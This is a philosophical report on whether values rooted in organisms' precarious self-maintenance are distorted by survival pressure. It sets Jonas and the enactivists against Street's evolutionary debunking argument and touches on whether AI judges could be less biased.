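# Are values that arise from staying alive distorted by the pressure to survive?

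## The question, the argument and the terms it uses

Living things have to work to stay alive. An animal takes in food, repairs damage and keeps its temperature and chemistry within limits, and if it stops for long it dies. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this fact about values, meaning what creatures pursue, avoid and care about and, in the human case, what they judge to be good or right. One tradition runs from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas to the enactivists, a school in cognitive science that understands minds through the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive. Its members hold that things matter only because some beings have a life to lose, so a being with nothing to lose would care about nothing and be unable to recognize value. Others, most famously Sharon Street in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), argue that the evolutionary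 history of these same creatures gives reason to doubt that their values match any independent moral truth. If the demands of surviving and breeding have distorted human judgement all along, a being that never faced them might judge more accurately.

The disagreement already bears on whether AI systems should decide high-stakes cases. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, describes the hope that AI systems will decide such cases more objectively than people do, but argues against handing some of them over. In Susienka's view, a defendant facing life in prison, or a patient refused cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for a human life and shares that person's vulnerability. This objection concerns respect, so it would stand even if the machine got every case right. Jonas's tradition supports the stronger objection that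 a judge with no life to maintain could not grasp the stakes.

This report calls that tradition's view the organic account of value. On this account, value enters the world with living beings, because each must keep itself going or cease to exist. Self-maintenance is the continuous activity by which an organism rebuilds and regulates the processes that make it up. A thing is precarious if those processes would run down once it stopped maintaining itself, so a mouse is precarious and a stone is not. An individual is viable while it stays within the range of conditions in which it can go on living. A non-precarious judge is an actual or imagined judge that does not have to maintain itself to exist, so its survival is not at stake. An angel would be one, and perhaps a computer program would be too.

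### Natural selection and fitness

The case for distrust depends on natural selection, which occurs when organisms of the same kind differ, parents pass on some of the differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring an organism leaves. Suppose that some birds in a population feel a stronger urge than others to feed their chicks, and that their chicks inherit this stronger urge. More of those chicks survive to breed, so after enough generations nearly every bird has it. This process requires no designer or foresight, and it shapes inclinations as well as physical traits.

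The attentive birds have greater fitness, a term that is hard to define. If fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains. On this view, fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, which an unlucky organism may never realise, just as a fragile glass may never break.

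Expected offspring in the next generation are still not quite the right thing to count. A bird that hatches a large brood may lose all of it because food that could have kept a few chicks alive is not enough for many. Variation between generations matters too. Suppose one organism leaves two offspring every generation, while another alternates between one and three, and their descendants do the same. Both average two. But over any two generations the first line multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the second by three (1 × 3), and the gap keeps growing. To handle such cases, the philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey define fitness as a long-run growth rate, averaged on a logarithmic scale over all the lines of descent an organism might found. On their definition the steady organism has a fitness of 2 and the erratic one about 1.73, the square root of 3.

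That definition does not include staying alive. Survival adds to fitness when it lets an organism breed or help its relatives, and an animal can be viable without leaving any descendants.

### Two senses of "survival pressure"

The phrase "pressure to survive" can therefore mean two different things. One is ancestral selection, the past effect of natural selection on the evaluative tendencies that living creatures now have. It worked on populations over many generations, through differences in who left descendants. Its effects can reach a person who feels no threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* gives the example of strict duties to family. An evolved tendency to favour kin may have helped to form "family first" customs, which may in turn inform people's judgements today.

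Present need means hunger, danger, pain or want that affects a person while they are making a judgment. A clear case is a castaway who has to divide the last of the water with strangers. Philosophers who believe in moral facts have long cited roughly similar influences to explain why people disagree about those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) mentions the distorting effects that these philosophers attribute to emotions, attitudes and interests.

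Present need and ancestral selection can each occur without the other. If the castaway had a full barrel, his present need would go, but he would keep any tendency he had inherited to put himself and his kin first. A machine that had to find its own electricity or shut down for good would have a present need but no ancestors. The two also serve different ends, since hunger and fear mostly protect the viability of the individual who feels them, whereas ancestral selection favoured fitness. Evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. If hungry people turned out to judge more harshly than fed people, that would be a finding about hunger, not about what selection had done to the values of both groups.

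### Moral realism and its denial

Calling a judgement distorted implies that it fails to match some standard, which in this argument is moral truth. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral truths. Moral realists, in the broad sense, hold that moral claims purport to report facts, as "Nyx is a black cat" does, and that at least some of them are true. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are reports. They think someone who calls theft wrong is expressing an emotion or taking a stand. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to state facts, but think there are no moral facts, just as there was no phlogiston for early chemists to describe.

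The argument about survival requires a more demanding form of realism, which is the one Street targets. On this view, some moral truths hold independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes, meaning what people desire, approve of or judge to be good. Street uses Hitler as an example. A realist agrees that Hitler's depravity depended on his values, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and universal human rights. But given the values he did have, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thought about it, then or on reflection. Mental states can still matter morally on this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* notes that there is little doubt that an act's moral status usually depends on such things as the intention behind it and the pain that follows. From here on, "moral realism" means this more demanding kind.

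Constructivists accept that there are evaluative truths but deny that these are independent of our attitudes. They hold that evaluative truth is fixed by what follows from the attitudes of beings who value things, once those beings have tested those attitudes against one another. On this view, a person can still be wrong about what he has reason to do, because his present opinion might not survive the testing. But all of his attitudes could not be mistaken once they were fully informed and fully tested.

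### How learning a belief's cause can undermine it

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, retell a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Because the pill would have produced the belief wherever baobabs grew, you have lost your justification for it and should suspend judgement until you have looked the matter up. The discovery does not show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does in fact grow wild in the north-west of Australia. Joyce's own version, quoted at length in Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, involves a pill for another true belief, that Napoleon lost at Waterloo.

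Epistemologists call this kind of news an undercutting defeater. It takes away the support for a belief, whereas a botanist's report that baobabs grow only in Madagascar would be direct evidence that the belief is false.

An evolutionary debunking argument puts natural selection in the place of the pill. It has a causal premise, that selection did much to shape some or all of our values, and an epistemic premise, that selection does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that those values lack justification. The argument depends mostly on the epistemic premise, because an evolutionary origin is not enough by itself to undermine a judgement. Humans also evolved the capacity to judge where boulders are, but it plausibly evolved in part because those judgements were accurate. Sinclair contrasts this with Joyce's account of morality, on which the capacity for moral judgement spread because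 it encouraged cooperation, and would have done so whether or not any moral judgement was true.

Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, maintains that such arguments presuppose objectivism, roughly the demanding realism described above. The example of etiquette makes this view plausible. As Dale and Saad remark, nobody tries to debunk the facts of etiquette by tracing their history, because we think our attitudes determine those facts, and if our attitudes had been different, etiquette would have been different too. Sinclair thinks such arguments need only the weaker assumption that moral judgements can be justified, and so can lose their justification.

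### The argument in six steps

Put the organic account of value together with evolutionary debunking and the following argument results.

1. Values arise from precarious self-maintenance: things matter to a being because it must keep itself going or cease to exist.
2. What aids survival and reproduction therefore shapes the content of those values.
3. What aids survival and reproduction need not be what is morally true.
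4. So values with this origin are unreliable guides to moral truth.
5. A non-precarious judge escapes this influence.
6. So a non-precarious judge is less biased than a living one, and is not blind.

Darwin illustrated step 3 in 1871, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people grew up as hive-bees do, he wrote, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of intervening.

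The argument combines ideas from two literatures that seldom cite each other. Step 1 comes from Jonas and the enactivists, and steps 3 and 4 come from the debunkers. Step 2 connects them by moving from how an individual keeps itself alive to what helped its ancestors reproduce. Steps 5 and 6 then turn the result against the tradition that supplied step 1. Even work on closely related questions can leave out both groups. Bloomfield (2022), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, cites several organisational accounts of biological function, which explain what an organ is for by its part in keeping the organism going, but does not cite Jonas, Street or Joyce. The word "value" also has a somewhat different meaning in each literature. Jonas and the enactivists use it for whatever is good or bad for an organism, even sugar for a bacterium. The debunkers mainly mean what people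 judge they have reason to do.

A critic can reject any of the six steps. An organism's need for food makes food useful to it, but one may still ask whether that makes anything morally good (step 1). *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on whether natural selection produced human morality in the way Street and Joyce suppose (step 2). What is adaptive and what is morally true may largely coincide, as they would if the philosopher David Copp is right that moral truths rest on the codes that enable societies to meet their basic needs (step 3).

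Values with a suspect history may still be reliable (step 4). People might correct them by reflection, though McKay (2023) rejects this hope in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* Or survival might itself be good, in which case beliefs that promote it would tend to be accurate. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because one further fact accounts for the match between evolved belief and moral truth. A judge that isn't alive may still get its values from living people (step 5). Dale and Saad warn that an AI system may inherit its makers' errors about value, and Susienka argues that nobody can entirely remove human bias from a system whose training data humans select. A judge might also be free of the bias but lack the knowledge it needs (step 6). "Life can be known only by life," Jonas wrote (quoted in Big Think), and if he was right, whatever spares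 a judge the pressure to survive also deprives it of that knowledge.

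## How value is said to arise from an organism's need to keep itself going

Step 1 of the argument derives values from precarious self-maintenance. On this account, an organism exists only by constantly working to exist, which gives it the goal of staying alive. Whatever helps it do so is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad. The organism itself responds to the difference, so the difference isn't just an observer's interpretation. Jonas argued for all of this from the nature of metabolism, the chemical turnover by which living things build and fuel themselves. The enactivists rebuilt his case with ideas from cell biology. Their usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, and most disputes about the account are about what one may say about that bacterium.

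### Jonas on metabolism

A stone doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Jonas explained in *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* that a piece of matter counts as the same piece because it has followed an unbroken path from its earlier place to its present one. A bacterium's matter, however, is always changing, because the bacterium takes in molecules, builds some of them into itself, breaks down other parts and expels the waste. Its form, meaning the way its matter is organised, stays the same, and survives only because the matter keeps changing. Jonas called a living being's identity "its own incessant production", and a being that merely continued to exist, as a stone does, would no longer be alive.

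Organisms are therefore both free from matter and dependent on it. No particular molecule is essential to the bacterium, but it must always consist of some molecules, and has to get new ones from a world that may not supply them. Greater freedom brings greater need. For example, an animal that can move can reach distant food, but it has to replace the energy it uses to move.

Jonas concluded from this that an organism has a stake in its own existence. In the letters, he says it has an overwhelming interest in its own life-process and calls it "by constitution egoistic". He later wrote that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". A stone has no such goal, because its existence doesn't depend on anything it does.

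Jonas also thought that even the simplest organisms have some trace of feeling. He reasoned that metabolism requires selective activity, since an organism must take in some things and keep away from others. He thought an organism could select in this way only if its surroundings could affect it from within. This last step is the weakest part of his reasoning, because an enzyme also binds one kind of molecule and not others, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. Evan Thompson and Giovanna Colombetti, two enactivists who draw heavily on Jonas, deny that bacteria are conscious. If they are right, sugar can be good *for* a bacterium without mattering *to* it in the way a meal matters to a hungry person.

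### Autopoiesis, and what makes sugar food

Jonas, a philosopher, had no worked-out theory of how matter could organise itself. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two biologists in Chile, supplied one in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which continuously regenerate the network and mark the system off as a distinct unit. The standard example is a single cell, whose chemical reactions make the membrane that holds together the chemicals those reactions need.

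In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined this theory with Jonas's philosophy. They started from Immanuel Kant's idea of a natural purpose, a thing whose parts produce one another and the whole. Kant thought that people cannot make sense of an organism without thinking of it as purposive, but he did not claim to know that the purpose belonged to the organism rather than to the way people judge it. Most modern biologists treat talk of purposes as a convenient way of speaking. Weber and Varela argued that the purposes are real, and that a cell has the basic purpose of maintaining its own identity because it exists only by producing itself.

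They thought a second purpose followed from this one. A cell that has to maintain itself gives significance to what surrounds it, so they distinguished its environment, the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is that environment as evaluated from the standpoint of keeping itself going. A bacterium in water where sucrose is more concentrated on one side tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which it meets more sugar, and then swims forward. The sucrose concentration is a physical fact that a chemist could measure even if there were no bacteria, but sucrose is food for the bacterium only because its metabolism can use the molecule.

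In this sense sugar is good relative to the bacterium, but its goodness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because it would nourish the bacterium whatever anybody thought. This is a modest sort of value, and much of the account's appeal comes from how little it assumes.

### From alive or dead to better and worse

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactivist, pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone does not explain why the bacterium should swim anywhere. Suppose one bacterium has enough fuel for ten hours and another has enough for ten minutes. Both are producing themselves, so both meet the definition of autopoiesis equally well, and each will keep meeting it until it dies. The definition distinguishes being alive from not being alive, but not doing well from doing badly.

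Di Paolo therefore added the condition of adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether its own state or its surroundings are moving it towards or away from breakdown, and change what it does accordingly. The adaptive bacterium swims up the gradient while it still has fuel. Enactivists call this activity sense-making and regard it as the most basic form of cognition. In their view, an organism makes sense of its surroundings when it regulates its interactions with them according to what they mean for its continued existence.

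Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, define "better" and "worse" in a computer model of a minimal metabolism. Earlier models had usually drawn a boundary around the states in which a system survives and treated "do not cross the boundary" as the only norm, so they could not represent an organism that fails and then recovers. In the new model, chemicals that promote their own production consume food from the surroundings. This process keeps going in the viable region of states, while in the precarious region it is still running but will die out unless conditions change. For each precarious state one can calculate the smallest lasting increase in food that would make the system viable again, and the larger the increase needed, the worse the state. Barandiaran and Egbert call the set of these quantities the normative field. Behaviour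 follows the norm when its effects tend to go in the direction given by the field, and the modellers made this possible by giving their system a simple mechanism for moving up food gradients.

The field gives degrees of badness but doesn't distinguish one viable state from another. Barrett objects in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that all enactive norms have this limitation. They forbid an organism to leave the range in which it can live, but every state within that range is equally good. A bacterium in no danger would then have no reason to move towards more sugar. Learning the cello, for example, is not usually a way to escape a threat, and Barrett doubts that enactive norms could ever "scale up" to explain enjoyment, creativity or growth.

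Some enactivists reply that one body contains several self-maintaining patterns. A habit or a conversation can also keep itself going, and so can have its own norms. This allows for many more values, but each still concerns the persistence of something that already exists. A smoking habit may also sustain itself while slowly killing the smoker, and if the habit has norms, they conflict with the smoker's viability. A defender of step 1 who accepts this reply can therefore no longer claim that all values serve staying alive.

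### What these norms leave out

If two bacteria are near a drop of sugar that is enough for only one of them, getting it would be good for each. The account provides no way to weigh one's good against the other's, no rule for dividing the drop, and no reason for either bacterium to care what happens to the other. Likewise, a bacterium that thrives in someone's lungs is doing well by its own norms, and the patient's illness is irrelevant to those norms.

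So this step yields norms of self-preservation, but none yet about fairness, cruelty or what anyone owes to anyone else. Jonas did not think survival was an adequate measure of a life. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, he wrote that if lasting were the point, life should never have begun, since the question is always "duration of what?" He later argued from the presence of purpose in nature to an objective good, but that argument needs further premises that do not follow from metabolism.

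The account has not fully explained even the ordinary concerns of animals. In the review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, Di Paolo praised Jonas's derivation of value from metabolism but found no comparable argument for the values that arrive with animal life. Jonas did describe how fear and desire become possible once there is a gap, in space and time, between a need and its satisfaction. He did not settle whether sex and the care of offspring ultimately get their value from metabolism, or whether evolution can create such values or only mould a concern that is already there. Caring for a chick does nothing for the parent's own metabolism and may well endanger it. Much of human morality concerns how people treat children, kin and strangers, and step 1 leaves the origin of that part largely unexplained.

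If the account succeeds, it shows that precarious self-maintenance is enough for some kind of value. The tradition also claims that it is necessary, so that nothing could matter to a being whose existence was secure, but this does not follow. Jonas's contrast with the stone gives the claim some support, since nothing can go well or badly for a stone. But a stone also has no thoughts, preferences or feelings, and the contrast does not show whether nothing matters to it because it lacks these or because it does not have to maintain itself.

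### Whether self-maintenance produces norms at all

Maturana, who helped to invent autopoiesis, never accepted that it implied purposes. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, defend his position. Their main argument starts from the circular organisation that enactivists themselves emphasise. The bacterium's movement affects how much sugar it senses, which in turn affects its movement. This loop passes through the surrounding water and has no beginning or direction. An observer can pick out the sugar and describe everything else as aimed at it, but nothing in the loop singles out that part over the others. Villalobos and Ward conclude that if the bacterium really is directed at sugar, something other than its circular organisation must make it so.

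Enactivists also point out that the bacterium interacts with some features of its surroundings and not with others. The critics reply that a candle flame depends on oxygen and is not sustained by inert gases such as argon, yet we don't say that it seeks or values oxygen. Jonas had seen the difficulty. Since flames and waves also keep their form while matter passes through them, he held that an organism must have something more, an inner identity that actively holds its form together. But this describes the required difference without explaining it.

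Requiring adaptivity excludes the flame, because a flame running out of oxygen does nothing to find more. Villalobos and Ward set adaptivity aside in their discussion, so their argument is strongest against the claim that circular organisation alone gives rise to purpose. Regulation alone is not enough either. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, but it would go on existing if the room froze. The most defensible version of the account requires both precariousness and adaptivity, which excludes the thermostat and the flame but includes the bacterium.

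The two critics made the broader charge in 2016 that Jonas projected human experience onto cells, against the evidence of science. In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) defend Jonas. They argue that modern scientists chose to look only for the prior causes of events, and that a method that leaves out purposes cannot show that nature has none. They add that anyone who denies the reality of purpose contradicts himself in practice, because he is arguing in order to persuade. They also argue that it would be strange if purpose had appeared only with humans, since we evolved from other organisms.

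These replies work better for people than for bacteria. The first removes an objection but gives no reason to believe in purposes. The second establishes purpose only in humans, as Hverven and Netland accept. The appeal to evolution makes it likely that other animals have purposes too, but it does not show that the first cells had them. Purposes could have evolved later, just as eyes evolved in creatures whose ancestors could not see at all.

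Hverven and Netland therefore place weight on Jonas's idea that we recognise purpose by meeting other living things, rather than by inferring it from our own case. This is plausible for a dog straining towards its food. But few people have observed a bacterium, and a biologist who watches one through a microscope may reasonably wonder whether its apparent purpose is an illusion. Hverven and Netland also think Jonas relied too much on a creature's resemblance to humans when judging how much purpose it has.

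Others doubt that a solitary organism could have norms of any kind. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule to criticise the enactivist attempt to explain norms without reference to society. Wittgenstein argued that following a rule requires a difference between getting it right and merely seeming to, and on a common reading only a shared practice can supply that difference. Enactivists can answer that the possibility of death supplies it for a bacterium, since a cell that swims away from its last source of food has gone wrong even if no community exists to correct it. That answer is good enough for norms about survival but much less convincing for norms about keeping promises.

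Enactivists disagree about purposiveness. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), some consider it the core of their approach, while others think it a pre-scientific crutch that the mathematics of dynamical systems will eventually replace. Some who find it implausible that bacteria have purposes would attribute purposes only to animals that can feel. This would make little difference to the argument about moral judgement, since human beings are precarious and plainly have purposes. But it would make feeling at least as good a candidate as metabolism for the source of value.

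### How a value could guide behaviour now

Even if survival sets a standard for the bacterium, that standard may not affect what the bacterium does. High levels of radiation are bad for people, for example, but people cannot sense them and so would not avoid them. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore distinguish establishing a norm from following one. Their model cell establishes its norms through its own chemistry, which determines the conditions in which it will die. But the modellers added the cell's tendency to swim up food gradients, and it would have been just as precarious if they had made it swim down them.

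A tabletop experiment by Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues presents the opposite problem. They put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one study. Within a minute the beads joined up into a branching tree. Such trees repair themselves when damaged, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get around obstacles. Their behaviour tends towards states that dissipate the incoming electrical energy faster. In this apparatus those happen to be states in which the tree persists, so it looks as if it were trying to survive. Like the bacterium, the tree responds to differences in its surroundings from moment to moment. But it is far from clear that the tree is an individual for whom persisting is good, since much of what keeps it together is the experimenters' equipment.

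The biologist and anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a system that would overcome this second difficulty. In his "autogen", a set of molecules that speed up one another's production also makes a by-product, which assembles itself into a shell much as a virus's shell does. The shell keeps the molecules from drifting apart. If something breaks it, the reactions can start again and rebuild it. Here the conditions for survival come from inside the system. The autogen lacks the versatility of the beads, though, because it can rebuild itself but doesn't search for anything.

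One way to combine the strengths of the three is to accept that simple organisms follow their norms by proxy. The bacterium cannot measure how close it is to death, but it responds to sugar, and more sugar usually means better prospects. The response counts as the bacterium's own if the processes that keep the bacterium alive also steer the response, for example if a well-fed cell swims less readily than a starving one. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest that any real influence of metabolism on behaviour may be enough.

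A proxy does not always track what it stands for. If a researcher mixed the sugar with a poison that the bacterium could not detect, the bacterium would still swim up the gradient and die. Its need to keep itself going makes the poisoned sugar bad for it but does not explain why it is drawn to sugar. This attraction evolved because, in ancestral populations, cells that swam towards sugar left more descendants than cells that did not.

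## Street's argument that evolution has shaped our values without regard to moral truth

Street thinks that human values have the same sort of origin as the bacterium's attraction to sugar. Our ancestors felt drawn to some ways of acting and repelled by others, and the feelings that led them to leave more descendants became common. Moral realists must then explain how this history relates to the moral truths they believe in. If they deny any relation, most of our values are probably wrong. If they reply that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, they rely on a poor scientific hypothesis. She calls this the Darwinian dilemma, and thinks we should respond by giving up realism rather than our values.

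### The evidence that selection shaped our values

Some values would quickly end a family line. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to act would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and one that saw kinship as a reason to harm someone would attack its own offspring. Street therefore expects selection to have shaped human values, and finds signs of this in judgements that people seem to accept across many cultures and periods. People think they have reason to do what keeps them alive and what benefits their relatives. They also think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindness, that altruistic people deserve praise, and that people who deliberately harm others deserve shunning or punishment.

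Street then reverses each judgement. Someone could believe that parents owe more to strangers than to their own children, or that someone's kindness to us is a reason to harm them. These beliefs involve no contradiction, but they are rare, and evolutionary biology offers an explanation. A gene that inclines its bearer to help relatives can spread because relatives often carry copies of it (kin selection). A tendency to return help can spread because those who return help keep receiving it (reciprocal altruism). If the reversed judgements were the common ones, that would be strong evidence against her premise.

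Street finds further support in chimpanzees, which seem to feel, without language, that some things call for certain responses. When one chimpanzee shares food with another, grooms it or backs it in a dispute over rank, the second seems to treat this as counting in favour of helping in return. Street admits that such claims need to be stated more precisely and tested, but she thinks the resemblance to human values is too close to ignore.

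Street argues that selection acted directly on "basic evaluative tendencies", the unreflective pulls that a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. She doesn't suppose that anyone inherits a moral principle. Animals were caring for their young long before any of them could state a principle or question it. And if one person accepts that we ought to help those who help us and another doesn't, the cause is more likely to be upbringing or culture than genes, which leaves selection little to act on. The basic tendencies were probably heritable for most of our history, and they later influenced the judgements that people make on reflection. People can still notice such a pull and decide to resist it. Street claims only that if the tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways.

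Street illustrates this by imagining people who evolved more like other animals. If we had evolved like lions, men would often feel that the situation demanded killing children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved like bonobos, we would feel that all sorts of occasions called for sex with all sorts of partners. If we had evolved like social insects, we would feel overwhelming devotion to the community and value our own survival only so far as it was useful to the community. Philosophers in these societies probably would not have arrived at our moral views.

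### If selection had nothing to do with moral truth

A realist could accept all this and say that selection is unrelated to moral truth. Street compares our position, on that view, to that of someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Since there is a huge number of possible values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the true ones, so most of our values would be mistaken.

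People have criticised their inherited values for thousands of years. Street agrees that this reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she denies that it gives us an independent way to correct evolution's influence, because we can question one value only by relying on others. A father who wonders whether he may favour his own children might appeal to the principle that everyone's suffering matters equally, but he then has to trust that principle or test it against something else he values. In this procedure, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, we adjust our particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. If evolution has distorted most of the judgements we start from, we are also relying on distorted judgements to examine them.

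Darwin's example of people raised like hive-bees shows how this could happen. These people might reflect carefully on their duty to kill their brothers, make their rules about it much more coherent, and conclude that the killing should be painless, without ever doubting that they had this duty.

Street thinks the same objection does not apply to science, even if scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs. Selection favoured accurate judgements about things like boulders and predators, so scientists start from beliefs that need not be mostly wrong, and can use the better ones to correct the worse.

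The contaminated-tools argument is convincing only if the contamination is thorough. Witnesses can expose one another's errors if they make different mistakes, but not if they all believe the same false rumour. If evolution left some of our moral starting points intact, or if culture supplied others, reflection might have something sound to work with. Street's reply to the defenders of reflection therefore depends on her first premise, that selection has influenced our values very heavily.

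### If selection tracked moral truth

Realists can instead hold that our ancestors benefited from recognising moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that humans might have evolved to respond to reasons, just as cheetahs evolved to run fast and giraffes to have long necks. She calls this the tracking account. It explains why certain values became widespread, so it has to compete with other scientific explanations.

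Street's rival explanation, the adaptive link account, is that evaluative tendencies spread because they linked our ancestors' circumstances to useful responses. The reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface provides the same kind of link, as does the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect. Unlike flytraps, humans consciously experience a response as called for and can reconsider whether it is, but the evolutionary advantage comes from the behaviour that follows.

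Suppose one of our ancestors gave another some meat, and the recipient felt that favours ought to be returned. To repay the gift, the recipient had to remember correctly who had given it, because helping the wrong individual might bring nothing back. Both accounts are consistent with selection having favoured accuracy about this fact, but they explain the feeling differently. On the tracking account, there really was a reason to repay the gift, and individuals who grasped such reasons did better. On the adaptive link account, individuals who felt this way repaid their helpers and so received more help, and the feeling would have been just as useful if no such reason existed.

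Street gives three grounds for preferring the adaptive link account:

- **Parsimony.** It explains the feeling by the help that followed, while the tracking account needs independent moral truths as well.
- **Clarity.** We can see how it helped to know about a fire, which could burn our ancestors, or a predator, which could eat them. It is much less clear how it helped to know a moral truth, especially if, as many realists think, such truths have no causal powers. Nor is it always useful to know more truths. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and would waste energy on the organ that detected them.
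- **Explanatory power.** The adaptive link account explains why we have these particular values. To say that people believe favours deserve a return because favours do deserve a return tells us very little. The tracking account does even worse with tendencies that many of us now reject, such as caring less about outsiders. The adaptive link account explains them too, because people who favoured their own group mostly helped relatives or those likely to help them back. It also explains why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

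The tracking account has more promise if moral facts are natural facts. Suppose the wrongness of ingratitude just is the damage it does to cooperation. Damaged cooperation can harm people, so our ancestors would have benefited from detecting it. Street replies that we would still have to know which natural facts are the moral ones. To work this out, philosophers rely on their existing moral judgements, which natural selection influenced. She thinks it even less likely that our ancestors benefited from tracking which natural facts are identical with moral facts.

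Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail, so realists can resist the dilemma. But the adaptive link account still looks like the better explanation of why we value returning favours, unless one already assumes that moral facts are facts about cooperation. That assumption would need a defence from outside evolutionary biology.

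### Whether moral knowledge could be a by-product

Our ancestors evolved general abilities to reason about the world, and people later used these to do astrophysics, though no one thinks that selection favoured astrophysics itself. A realist could say that moral knowledge arose in the same way, as the by-product of some other useful ability.

Street argues that if that ability was unrelated to moral truth, then a capacity suited to discovering moral truths appeared by sheer accident. By-products are common in evolution, but she thinks that recognising moral truths would take a sophisticated and specialised capacity, which could no more plausibly have arisen by accident than the fully developed human eye. The first traces of an eye may have been a by-product of something else, but selection then refined them because seeing was useful. A realist who says the same about moral knowledge has returned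 to the tracking account, as has one who says that the original ability already included some basic grasp of moral truth.

The comparison with the eye assumes that moral knowledge needs something like a special organ, but a realist may think that it takes only general reasoning, the same ability that made astrophysics possible. General reasoning can detect contradictions and show that a distinction between two cases is arbitrary. Some philosophers, among them Parfit and Peter Singer, think that we can reach moral truths in a way that is sufficiently independent of our evolved biases. But reasoning needs premises. It can show that I am inconsistent if I condemn cruelty to my neighbours and permit it to foreigners, but it cannot settle by itself whether I should condemn both or permit both. Unless at least one moral premise is evident to reason alone, the by-product reply is open to the contaminated-tools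 argument.

### Whether selection shaped morality as Street supposes

All of these replies grant that natural selection had an enormous influence on the content of our values. Street says her evolutionary claims are speculative, and that her argument shows only what would follow if they were roughly true. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Arnon Levy and Yair Levy argue that these claims are probably not true. According to them, most scientists and philosophers who study the matter attribute the content of moral norms mainly to culture. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and gay rights have changed greatly within centuries or even decades, far too quickly for genetic evolution to explain.

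They also suspect that Street chose convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, that they should not eat meat, or that the interests of future generations matter, and it is hard to see how any of these beliefs would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Other beliefs plausibly would have helped, such as that contraception is wrong or that a man may kill his stepchildren, but they are far from universal. Street can say that culture and reflection have led people away from their basic tendencies. But the more cases she explains this way, the less reason there is to think that evolutionary influence saturates our values.

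The biological theories Street mentions don't predict her examples neatly. Kin selection favours helping a relative only when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *r* is the genetic similarity between the two, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success. Between a parent and child, *r* is one half. A sacrifice that costs the parent 1 unit and gives the child 3 passes the test, since half of 3 is more than 1. If the child gains only 1.5, the sacrifice fails the test, and the theory predicts a conflict between parent and child. Nothing in the formula corresponds to the belief that family comes first. Models of reciprocal altruism are also limited, because most describe exchanges between two individuals who differ only in strategy, while morality often has to deal with large groups and differences of rank.

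More seriously, both sets of models explain only behaviour. They can show why an animal would help its sister, but not why a person would believe that she ought to help hers. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* points out that if the animal already behaves usefully, it is unclear what a moral judgement would add. Street would have to answer that the basic tendency makes the animal help, and that the judgement came later and put the tendency into words. This is plausible, but she only sketches how it happened.

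The common judgements are also less uniform than Street's list suggests. Almost every society forbids incest, but societies differ over which relatives the prohibition covers. All or nearly all societies restrict harm, yet some permit it against outsiders, women or disabled people. Researchers led by Jean Ensminger and Joseph Henrich had people in many societies play games in which they divided a sum with another player, and found that both the offers people made and the offers they would accept varied substantially. The judgements that all societies share may amount to no more than a rule against harming people indiscriminately. Intelligent people could have invented such a rule repeatedly, just as people everywhere have worked out that they should cover their heads in strong sun.

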